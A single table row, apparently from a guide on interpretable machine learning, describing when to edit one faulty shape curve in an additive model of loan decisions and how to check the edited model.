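| Editing an additive model | One curve has a fault that an expert can identify | The other curves and any pair terms | Look at the curves of correlated features; test the edited model on loans approved at random |
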